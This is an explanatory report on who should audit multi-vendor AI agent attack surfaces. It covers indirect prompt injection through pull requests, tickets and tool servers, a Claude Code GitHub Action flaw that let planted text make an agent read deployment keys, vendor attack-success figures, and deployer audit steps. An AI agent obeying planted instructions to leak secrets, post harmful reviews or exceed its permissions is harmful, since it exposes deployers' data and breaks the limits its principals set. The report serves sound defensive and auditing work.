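# Who should audit the attack surfaces of AI agents across vendors, and why no single security framework covers them

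## The parts of an AI agent that can be attacked, and who controls each

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools to take actions such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. A company usually takes the model from one supplier, runs the agent on another supplier's machines, connects it to services that others operate, and adds its own settings. The agent's attack surface, meaning all the points through which an outsider can influence the system or extract something from it, spans all of these parts. Each supplier can examine the part it made, but it is much less clear who should examine the assembled system. The answer depends a good deal on what each party can see and change.

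One example is a software company that uses an agent to review code. The company keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Anyone who wants to change the code submits a pull request containing the proposed change, a title and a description. Each new pull request starts a job on a temporary machine. The agent reads the change and the discussion about it, looks up related tickets in the company's bug tracker, and posts its review as a comment.

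Six parts make this work, and they have four owners. Vendor A supplies the model and the harness, the software around the model that turns its output into actions and enforces permissions. Vendor B runs the code-hosting platform and the runner, the machine that executes the job. Developer C operates a tool server, a program that gives the agent access to an outside service, here the bug tracker. The agent connects to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. The software company is deployer D, the organisation that configures the agent and puts it to work. D supplies the sixth part, the configuration, which contains the agent's permissions and the secrets (passwords, keys and access tokens) that the job uses to log in to other services.

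Published descriptions divide an agent into different parts. Anthropic (2026), in response to a request for information from the US standards institute NIST, listed four layers: model, tools, harness and execution environment. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, separated the harness from the environment in which the agent acts (files, browsers, databases) and from the platform that delivers it to customers. Both divide the agent by how it is built, but dividing it by owner is more useful for auditing. The configuration, including its permissions and secrets, then becomes a separate part because no supplier sets it.

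### What each owner can see, change and test

| Owner | Parts | Can see | Can change | Can test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | Model, harness | Text that reaches the model, the model's replies, its own code | Training, attack filters, built-in limits on tools | Model and harness in a laboratory set-up |
| Vendor B | Platform, runner | Platform events, job logs, network traffic | Isolation of the job, default permissions | The platform's rules and the runner's isolation |
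| Developer C | Tool server | Requests that arrive at the server | What the server returns | The server's code and login checks |
| Deployer D | Configuration (permissions and secrets) | Its own settings, and the logs that suppliers provide | Which tools, secrets and powers the agent gets | The assembled system, within the suppliers' terms |

Vendor A has the widest reach, because a new version of its model or harness can protect every customer who installs it. But A does not know what D has stored on the runner. Anthropic conceded that training a model to pause before harmful actions has limits, because the harm often depends on circumstances outside the model's input. It also observed that most security evaluation focuses on the model, while the harness and execution environment determine how much damage a successful attack does. A model vendor has some interest in that view, because it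 moves part of the burden to customers. But the mechanism is hard to dispute, since a misled agent can do far more harm on a machine full of passwords than on a sealed one.

Liu concluded that evaluators should examine the deployed system, citing WildClawBench, a benchmark in which changing the harness while keeping the tasks the same affected the results. But WildClawBench measures how well agents complete tasks, so it supports the point about security only by analogy.

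Vendor B decides how much access the parts of a job have to one another. On GitHub, which Microsoft owns, everything in an automated job shares a single trust domain by default, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026). Any program in the job can reach the login tokens and tool servers that the others use. This default was convenient when jobs ran fixed scripts. For agents, GitHub has built a stricter setup that confines the agent to its own container and keeps logs at the firewall, the connection to the model and the gateway to the tools. GitHub also documents that it restricts what its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, receives, by withholding comments from people without write access to the repository and stripping out hidden characters. A company that runs another vendor's agent on GitHub cannot assume it gets the same protection.

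Developer C is the least visible of the four. If C hosts the tool server remotely, C can change its behaviour after D has approved it, which makes any earlier examination out of date. Anthropic noted that the agent has no way to detect such a change. A locally installed tool, by contrast, stays at a version that D can inspect.

Deployers control more of an agent than many of them probably realise. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes how a customer's administrators can turn the agent's firewall on or off across all repositories, or leave the choice to each repository, which is the default. Deployers can also supply their own runners, the machines on which the agent works. GitHub recommends its hosted machines, which start fresh for each job, but a deployer that uses its own takes over a part that GitHub would otherwise control. Because these choices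 change who controls each part, an auditor has to establish who controls what before testing anything.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent follows as if it were an instruction. An agent that reviews code on a public repository is easy to attack this way because it has to read pull request descriptions, which almost anyone can write. Security writers call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in.

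The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor enters a fragment of database code into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this remedy does not work for prompt injection. A harness joins the vendor's standing instructions, the deployer's request, the pull request and any tool output into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token from everything before it, and nothing in that operation separates commands from other text.

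Vendors try to add the separation afterwards by putting outside text between delimiters, labelling each stretch of the sequence by its role (system, user, tool) and training the model to rank the roles. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) described delimiters and labels as useful practice that creates no hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) attributed successful injections to models mistaking the role of a text, and reported that the degree of confusion predicts whether an attack works. It also cited experiments in which human attackers, and automated attacks that adapt to the defence, succeeded almost every time against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks, so those scores would have misled an auditor who relied on them.

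Sources disagree about whether prompt injection can be fixed. David C saw a good chance that nobody will ever properly mitigate it, and advised designers to limit what a misled model can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) described separating instructions from data as an open research problem, and added that even a full solution would not stop attacks that use false data, which can corrupt what an agent passes to its tools without containing any instruction.

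A more hopeful approach is to move the defence out of the model. CaMeL, a 2025 design, turns the user's command into a program in a restricted language, and an interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. In its 2026 brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, credited CaMeL with deterministic guarantees, which hold whatever the model does. But these guarantees cover only the policies that somebody has written, and the model itself is as susceptible as before. For the code reviewer, A can make injection rarer and build a stricter harness, but the damage from the remaining injections depends heavily on B, C and D.

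### Three conditions for a leak

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three conditions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that together let an injection steal data: the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send information out. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails.

In the code-review example, the conditions come from different owners. D's secrets and unpublished code are the private data. The untrusted content arrives through B's platform, and perhaps also through C's server if outsiders can file tickets in the bug tracker. The data may leave through a public comment on B's platform, a network request from the runner, or a call to C. Each of these has an ordinary use, so an owner who inspects only its own part may find nothing wrong.

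Microsoft (2026) described a flaw that shows the combination in a real product, Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside a GitHub job. The harness isolated the tool that runs commands from the job's secrets, but did not isolate the tool that reads files. Text from an outsider could therefore make the agent read a key belonging to the company that set up the job. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated this in their laboratory and reported it on 29 April 2026. Anthropic released a fix on 5 May. Microsoft had also seen injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' agents, but it mentions no theft through this flaw.

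Willison wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected in their own products, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Anthropic's repair of its harness suggests that a vendor can also remove a weakness that matters only in combination with other people's parts. Willison therefore goes too far in telling users who combine tools themselves that "there's nothing those vendors can do to protect you", but he is right that no vendor can check every combination in advance.

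Microsoft recommends a stricter version of the rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which no workflow may do all three of the following: process untrusted input, have access to secrets, and change things or communicate outward. The code reviewer must read strangers' text and post comments, so under this rule it can't have access to secrets, but the job needs at least one, the key for calls to A's model. GitHub's stricter arrangement avoids this conflict by keeping the key in a separate proxy, which forwards the agent's requests without giving it the key.

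An agent that meets the rule can still do harm. GitHub pointed out that an agent without any secrets can flood a repository with pointless pull requests or insert objectionable links. Willison's conditions are a test for data leaks, so a deployer has to ask separately what the agent could damage.

### Audits, other kinds of test, and the public record

In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found widespread agreement among those who answered NIST that established security principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote one of the responses, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, for the AI search company Perplexity. They said that agents change assumptions about the separation of code from data, the boundaries of authority and how predictably a program runs.

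An audit is an examination against stated criteria, with a stated scope and recorded evidence. People also use the word loosely for at least three other activities. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system within agreed limits and report any ways in they find. A model evaluation runs a model through a fixed set of tasks or attacks and measures, for instance, how often an injection succeeds. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, and they choose where to look within the company's rules.

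All of these can supply evidence to an audit. The audit adds an account of coverage, meaning the share of a stated list of parts, connections or threats that somebody has tested. A's model could score well, a penetration test of B's runner could find no way in, and C's bounty could attract no reports, even though nobody had tested whether text from C's server can lead the agent to D's secrets. A vendor's own testing is not an independent audit either. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that companies test their agents' resistance to prompt injection by their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results.

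An advisory is a public notice that describes for users a flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, used so that different companies and tools refer to the same one. The usual severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much harm follows. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 and above are critical. The published base score describes the flaw in general and does not reflect what D keeps on its runner.

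These labels matter because software acts on them. GitHub's coding agent checks each outside package it adds to a project against a database of advisories for vulnerabilities scored high or critical. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, had published more than 255 advisories, and that many of its flaws had no CVE. According to the paper, most tools for managing software updates rely on CVEs, so security teams may never see a flaw without one.

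### Three meanings of "responsible"

The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility of developers, deployers, tool providers and users. Few would disagree, partly because "responsible" can mean three things. A party may be able to test a part of the agent, which requires access, skill and permission. It may be able to fix the part, which requires control over it. Or it may be liable under a contract or the law for the resulting harm.

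In the Claude Code case, different parties did the testing and the fixing. Microsoft's researchers tested Anthropic's harness. An hour of automated probing from outside produced nothing useful, and they found the flaw only after giving an AI model the harness's code to analyse. They could not repair it for other users, so Anthropic did. The companies whose keys were exposed could reduce their own risk without waiting for the new version, by taking secrets out of the job or stopping strangers from triggering it. If a thief had run up charges on a stolen key, the company that owned it would probably have noticed the loss first. Whether it could recover the money from Anthropic or GitHub would depend on contract and law.

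Arguments about who should audit often shift between different meanings of "responsible." The deployer, D, may be legally liable but cannot retrain A's model or rewrite C's server. A vendor that says it takes responsibility for its model has promised to test and fix one of the six parts, but has not said who pays when the other five are involved.

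## The case for each vendor auditing its own agent

The simplest proposal is for every company to audit what it sells. In the code-review example, vendor A would examine its model and harness, vendor B its platform and runner, and developer C its tool server. The main argument for this is that vendors have better access. Vendor A can read its harness's source code, retrain its model and, as far as its contracts allow, study logs from many customers. Outsiders usually start with much less, as Microsoft's researchers did when they first probed Anthropic's harness.

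A vendor can also fix a flaw for all its customers. After previewing its browser extension, Anthropic added safeguards that it said substantially improved safety across all Claude models, so even customers who had never heard of the attacks benefited. Deployer D might find the same weakness but could protect only itself.

A vendor can repair some weaknesses in its own agent before release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) relays OpenAI's account of a drop in its new models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, and this partly solved the problem, as Mowshowitz reads it. Most outside testers would have found the weakness only after release, and would then have had to wait for OpenAI to act.

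Vendors also want to protect their reputations. In July 2026 Anthropic published a comparison in which prompt injection succeeded ten times as often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as against its own Claude Opus 5. A company that expects rivals to publish such numbers has a reason to find its own weaknesses first. But this pressure requires that buyers can see and compare results, which they can't do for most agents.

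### Frameworks for catastrophic risk and guidance for products

Vendors publish several kinds of safety document that buyers can easily confuse. A frontier safety framework is a company's policy on capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. It sets thresholds for those capabilities and the safeguards the company will apply when a model reaches one. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tracked categories as biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic evaluates models for risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment.

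These evaluations don't measure whether a stranger can take over an agent by writing a comment on a pull request. OpenAI's cybersecurity rating, for example, describes what a model can do to other people's systems. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led testing, and built working exploits for them. A much weaker model could stay below every threshold and still follow almost any instruction planted in the text it reads.

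The rating is somewhat relevant to prompt injection, because a hijacked agent that can write exploits is more dangerous than one that can't. But it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could hijack the agent. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction between attacks on agents and criminals' use of agents to attack others.

Vendors report prompt injection results in system cards, which they publish alongside their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection under robustness, next to jailbreaks and far from the chapter on preparedness. It gives the topic about two pages, compared with nearly thirty for monitoring the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's cards gives prompt injection about nine pages, with separate parts for coding, computer use, browser use and a live bug bounty. Page counts are a crude measure, but Anthropic's separate parts let a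 customer look for the kind of agent it plans to use.

Product security guidance is instead meant to help people build safer agents. Google has a general guide to protecting AI systems, the Secure AI Framework, and published a paper on agents in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum cites that paper for the advice to give an agent only the actions and resources it needs. Microsoft's Prompt Shields service screens text for signs of injection. OpenAI has described a protection that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't publicly indexed, since an attacker can hide stolen data in a made-up address.

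In October 2025 Meta published the Agents Rule of Two, which Microsoft recommends in a stricter form. The Forum suggests keeping Willison's three conditions apart in higher-risk uses, but warns that this may make agents less useful. Deployers can build better agents by following such guidance, but they can't learn from it whether the vendor's own product withstands attack.

### What vendors report on prompt injection

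Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, since succeeded by Opus 5.5, includes results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the test used 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against the older Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

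Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result depended on auto mode, a set of safeguards that checks what the model reads and uses a separate classifier to review risky actions before the agent carries them out. Without auto mode, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. Zero successes in 129 scenarios also doesn't rule out a low success rate. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, which they are not, a true success rate of about 2.3% would still produce no successes one time in twenty.

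An agent's measured attack success rate can vary greatly with the type of task. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6, an attack on a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic published both results, but a vendor that tested only coding could have truthfully reported a rate of zero.

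The number of attempts also matters, and a buyer can't easily convert the success rate for one number of attempts into the rate for another. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate for one strong attack on Gray Swan's benchmark. The formula gives about 38% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The attempts were evidently not independent, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

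Vendors can also count successes differently. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each test environment. It calculated the success rate as a share of all attacks, and warned that even 1% "represents meaningful risk". A 1% rate could mean that one attack succeeded in every environment, or that the successes were concentrated in a few and up to 99% of environments resisted every attack. A deployer can't tell which from the percentage alone.

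Test results also depend on what the attacker knows. Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks are a fixed collection, whereas Anthropic's browser attacker could try and combine many techniques already known to work. Neither quite matches a criminal who has studied one deployer's agent for weeks. A low attack success rate on a fixed collection gives limited reassurance, because high-scoring models have done badly against adaptive attacks.

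TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that failure rates in OpenAI's tests were low for direct injection and higher for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. The second result matters more for the code reviewer, because pull requests and tickets are outside content.

The figures for Google's Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's own Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models from different vendors on 17 indicators. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, attackers had a 2.3% chance of compromising Gemini 4 Argon across 15 attacks, and a 2.5% chance for Gemini 4 Carbon. The figure for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

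VentureBeat reported that two components of Meta's LlamaFirewall, which puts guardrails around a model, cut the success rate of attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. VentureBeat also pointed out that Meta's figures come from testing the guardrails on this benchmark, not from testing a product that a security team would recognise.

| System | Tested by | Conditions | Successful attacks | Reported by |
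|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, on Gray Swan's benchmark | Coding, tools and graphical interfaces; 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Space Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same comparison | Same | 20.0% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 as browser agent | Anthropic | 129 scenarios, auto mode on | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Direct injection; injection through tools and outside content | Low; higher | TechRepublic |
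| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | Indirect injection; 15 attacks | 2.3% | UA.News |
| LlamaFirewall | Meta | Two guardrails together on AgentDojo | 1.75% | VentureBeat |

Only the first two rows can be compared directly. The Gemini row also comes from Gray Swan and also involves 15 attacks, but the Claude versions and the tests may differ between the two exercises. Comparing the rows would put Opus 5, at 2.0%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3%, whereas Gemini led in the tracker itself, with the Claude models close behind. Differences in the model versions or tests would be enough to reverse a gap of 0.3 percentage points.

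Cisco, which sells AI security products, found a similar problem when it tested 15 models from five vendors. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. When the attacks were spread over a conversation, the order reversed, with success rates of 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and 16.2% for Opus 4.6. The choice of test can therefore decide which vendor looks safer. Cisco sent its prompts directly to the models, so these rates do not carry over to attacks planted in text that an agent reads.

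A shared set of tests would help. In *GPT 5.5* (April 2026), Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, asked all laboratories to run every test that any of them runs, partly so that readers could compare the results. Gray Swan's tracker partly does this for models. According to UA.News, the firm pays for its public assessments itself and keeps control of the conclusions. It also developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, a vendor whose model it ranks, although Nvidia's very poor injection score doesn't suggest favouritism. The tracker still doesn't show how a model behaves with D's own combination of tools and permissions.

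### How much vendors disclose

The figures above come mostly from large companies that chose to publish them. The results are much worse in a broader sample. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents selected from 95 candidates. Each had to be publicly available, serve general purposes, work with little oversight, and use tools to change things outside the conversation. The index covers 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. It includes Claude Code but excludes GitHub Copilot, which it classes as a coding-only agent.

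Seven of the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent as of 31 December 2025, and at least one other person checked each entry. They used public documents and did not attack the agents or run benchmarks. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Fewer than a quarter responded, and only four offered substantive comments.

The team found no published results from internal safety testing for 25 of the 30 agents. It found no information about third-party testing for 23, and documented such testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. The remaining four fit neither description. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card written for the agent itself, and seven had documented defences against prompt injection.

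Disclosure varied widely between vendors. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Moonshot and Manus had information in one each. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had penetration-tested its Breeze agents, but it published neither the method nor the results, so a prospective customer would not know what the test covered.

These numbers measure disclosure, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a company may test far more than it publishes. The Index is also a snapshot of a market that has since changed, and it covers safety more broadly than resistance to attack. It still weakens the argument from reputation, because a vendor can't lose much standing over test results that nobody outside the company has seen. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little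 about safety in *The AI Agent Index*, an earlier edition with different criteria.

Almost all the agents in the Index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which helps the case for vendor audits. A thorough examination of these three model families would benefit much of the market, and their developers are the obvious people to begin it. Staufer and colleagues accept that this concentration could simplify evaluation, but they warn that buyers and regulators may take false assurance from documents that cover only the model, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and on how much freedom its deployer gives it.

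### What a vendor cannot answer for

The closest the vendors have to a joint position is a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The brief draws on discussions with security experts inside and outside the Forum. Its central recommendation is that security guidance should be specific to each party and cover the layers that party directly controls.

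Under this division, model developers anticipate how others will probably use their models, assess the general risks and work on defences against injection. They also help others in the chain add safeguards. Deployers isolate the agent, limit its access, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs where appropriate. Users decide how much trust and permission to give it.

The Forum is much vaguer about companies that supply tools or harnesses. It lists them among the parties with a role in security but describes only what they supply. It also doesn't ask anyone to examine the assembled agent. All four owners in the code-review example could follow the Forum's advice and still leave the connections between their parts untested.

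Vendors have practical reasons for auditing only their own agents. Vendor A can run its agent on vendor B's machines as any customer might, but it can't read B's private code, and vendor C can change a remote tool server after A has tested it. The Forum concedes that an agent's tools may give it weaknesses that the AI developer doesn't know about. Some vendors respond by offering directories of tools they have vetted, which probably helps with popular tools, but customers can usually still add others.

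The problem is worse for companies that build agents on other companies' models. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose between models from different providers. These companies can test how each model behaves in their product, but they can't inspect its training or correct the model if it performs badly. They can only add safeguards around the model or stop offering it.

The customer's settings are even harder for a vendor to know. In HubSpot's agent builder, actions need a person's approval by default, but a business can change that setting, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product in which neither side fully controls or sees the other's contribution. Customers can't examine how the underlying model works, and HubSpot can't foresee everything they will use its builder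 for.

A vendor's own products can differ from what its customers build. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company supplies safety instructions, than through its programming interface without them. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic recommends that developers using the interface add comparable safeguards. The comparison covered harmful requests from users, not prompt injection. But a deployer that reads the claude.ai results and builds on the interface without adding safeguards could easily overestimate its protection.

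Vendors reply that they can't be responsible for settings they don't control. This is hard to dispute in the case of D's secrets, and many customers would object if A tried to find out which keys they keep. Requiring A to audit every customer's installation would also mean giving it access to B's and C's systems, which A has no right to demand.

The reply is less convincing for defaults, because the vendor chooses them. A can test its agent as shipped, then with the common safeguards switched off, and publish both results with the settings used for each. Anthropic did this when it reported results for its browser agent with and without auto mode. A could also test a deliberately careless installation, with broad permissions and fake secrets, to show customers how much damage a successful injection might do. A would not learn from any of these tests that D's bug tracker accepts tickets from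 strangers.

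## The case for the deploying organisation auditing the whole system

Deployer D knows whether strangers can file tickets in its bug tracker, because D chose that setting. It also knows which secrets the code-review job holds, and it is the only one of the four owners that has all six parts running together. The others have to guess how customers will combine their products. D can test the combination it uses, which is the main reason for making deployers audit the whole system.

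D also decides what the agent may access, and it can withdraw a key or stop the job without waiting for a supplier. The fix in the Claude Code case took six days, but a customer that knew about the flaw could have removed its secrets from the job in an afternoon.

Security specialists at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, have proposed measuring this kind of delay in "attack surface minutes", the time a vulnerability stays exploitable before controls contain it. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), the measure should help companies decide, for example, when to replace periodic scans with continuous monitoring. Six days is 8,640 minutes, not counting the time before Microsoft found the flaw. But a deployer can shorten the delay only if somebody tells it about the flaw, and researchers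 usually keep their reports private until the vendor has a fix.

### Shared responsibility in cloud computing

People who want more from deployers often borrow cloud computing's shared responsibility model. The cloud provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart, and the customer secures what it puts there, including its data, accounts and settings. If a customer opens a storage folder to the public and strangers copy the contents, the customer is at fault. How much the customer has to secure depends on the service. A company that rents a bare virtual machine has to update the operating system itself, while a company that buys a finished email service only has to manage its accounts and settings.

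Much of this also applies to agents. AWS tells organisations to secure their existing software, tools and configurations against well-known risks, because agents are built on top of them. D is clearly responsible for its own secrets and permissions.

The model fits less well where the parts interact. A cloud provider can promise to keep customers apart whatever they run on its machines. A can't make a comparable promise about its AI model, because the AI model's behaviour depends on the text and tools that D gives it. An agent that reads a malicious document may follow instructions in it, whereas a storage service only stores the document.

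An agent system also involves more parties than the cloud model assumes, and C may have no contract with A or B. If a stranger's pull request makes the agent leak a key, several parties have contributed to the leak. The model followed the planted text, the harness let it read the key, D had put the key there, and B's platform started the job. Each supplier could blame someone else. Proponents of deployer audits avoid this dispute by making D responsible for auditing the connections, since only D can see all of them.

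### A deployer's audit, step by step

D would start by listing its agents. Each one needs an owner, a purpose, limits on its access and a plan for retiring it, according to Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026). This list is harder to maintain than a list of employees. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, explained in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that a developer can create, change or delete an agent inside an application without involving the company's central identity system. The code reviewer may exist only as a settings file in one repository, and another team can copy and alter that file. D would probably learn more by searching its repositories for such files than by asking each team what it runs.

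The next step is to trace every piece of text that can reach the model and find out who can write it.

| Text the agent reads | Who can write it | What D has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description and comments of a pull request | Almost anyone, on a public repository | Whether a stranger's request starts the job |
| The proposed code and its documentation | The same people | Whether the agent treats any of these files as its own settings |
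| Tickets from the bug tracker | D's staff, perhaps customers | Whether outsiders can file or edit tickets |
| Tool descriptions and replies from C's server | C, or anyone who breaks into the server | Whether they can change after D has approved the tool |

D then lists the agent's credentials and tools. The job probably holds a key for A's model, a token for B's platform and another for C's server. For each, D records what it permits, when it expires and who else uses it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, explains that a fixed key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who finds it can use it, and that developers often leave keys in configuration files and logs. The post therefore recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and technical measures that tie a token to its rightful holder.

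The code reviewer needs to read the repository and post comments. If its token also lets it change code, a successful injection can do more damage. The agent should also have its own account. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* pointed out that when an agent uses an employee's account, the log may not show which of them acted. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend a policy engine, a program outside the model that checks every tool call and blocks whatever D hasn't expressly allowed. They consider this the most important design pattern for securing agents.

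Once these lists are complete, D tests the assembled workflow, preferably on a copy that contains only fake secrets. A tester with an outsider's account submits pull requests and tickets with planted instructions, then looks for the fake secrets in comments, network traffic and requests to C. Because the model's replies vary, one clean run is weak evidence that the workflow is safe. If an attack works 1% of the time, the tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. D would have to repeat these runs for every route in the table.

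A cheaper test is to assume that an attacker has already misled the model. The tester uses the agent's credentials to make forbidden tool calls directly, and checks whether the policy engine, the firewall and the platform refuse them. These parts follow fixed rules, so a refusal is much better evidence than a harmless reply from the model. D can run this test without access to the model's internals. The approach fits the specialists' principle, quoted by Help Net Security, that "the model is never the control".

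Many companies also rely on a person to approve risky actions. The AWS and SANS specialists want a person to review every high-impact action, however confident the system is. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. An audit should therefore count the requests and check whether anyone ever refuses one. If the code reviewer sends dozens of approval requests a day and nobody has refused one in months, D shouldn't count approval as much of a safeguard.

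D also needs logs that the agent can't alter. If the runner disappears when the job ends, it has to send its records elsewhere while it works, through an account that can add entries but not edit them. Even then, D will have only part of the record. Parnes (2026), a security vendor's executive, observes in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the AI vendor holds the record of the agent's steps while the deployer holds the logs of its own systems. D might see that the agent used a key but not which text led it to do so.

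D needs to know what is normal before it can spot unusual behaviour in these logs. The specialists recommend starting with the riskiest agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the alarms. Those agents keep running in the meantime, so alarms can't replace limits on access.

D has to repeat the audit after each update to the model, harness, tools, platform or its own settings. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, calls it "identity drift" when an agent's capabilities grow while its authorisation stays the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. A new model might, for instance, use a permission that the old one never used. D can rerun the quick tests of fixed rules automatically and save the long series of injection tests for larger changes.

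### Official guidance on identity and access

Much of this audit depends on knowing which agent acted and on whose authority. NIST is working on this through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with industry. On 27 October 2026 it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten tenets. Booth wrote the paper with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE.

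According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles require an organisation to give every agent its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. Rules separate from the agent's own decision-making should determine what it may do, and the system should log the agent's actions in tamper-evident records that it can't alter.

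The tenets address impersonation, stolen credentials, the gradual build-up of permissions, and prompt injections that trick an agent into extending its reach. They also cover the "confused deputy", a program that someone manipulates into using legitimate powers they lack themselves. D's code reviewer is an obvious candidate, because a stranger who can't read D's secrets may be able to get the agent to read them. NIST's remedy combines explicit delegation, minimal access, rules kept separate from the agent's reasoning, and access decisions that are always the same in the same circumstances.

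These measures limit what a misled agent can reach, but not how it uses the permissions it still has. As Desai pointed out about permissions in general, a manipulated agent can do something nobody intended without breaking any of its access rules. If an injection leads the code reviewer to praise a dangerous change, the agent still had permission to post that comment. D needs a separate rule for that case, such as requiring a person to review every change before accepting it.

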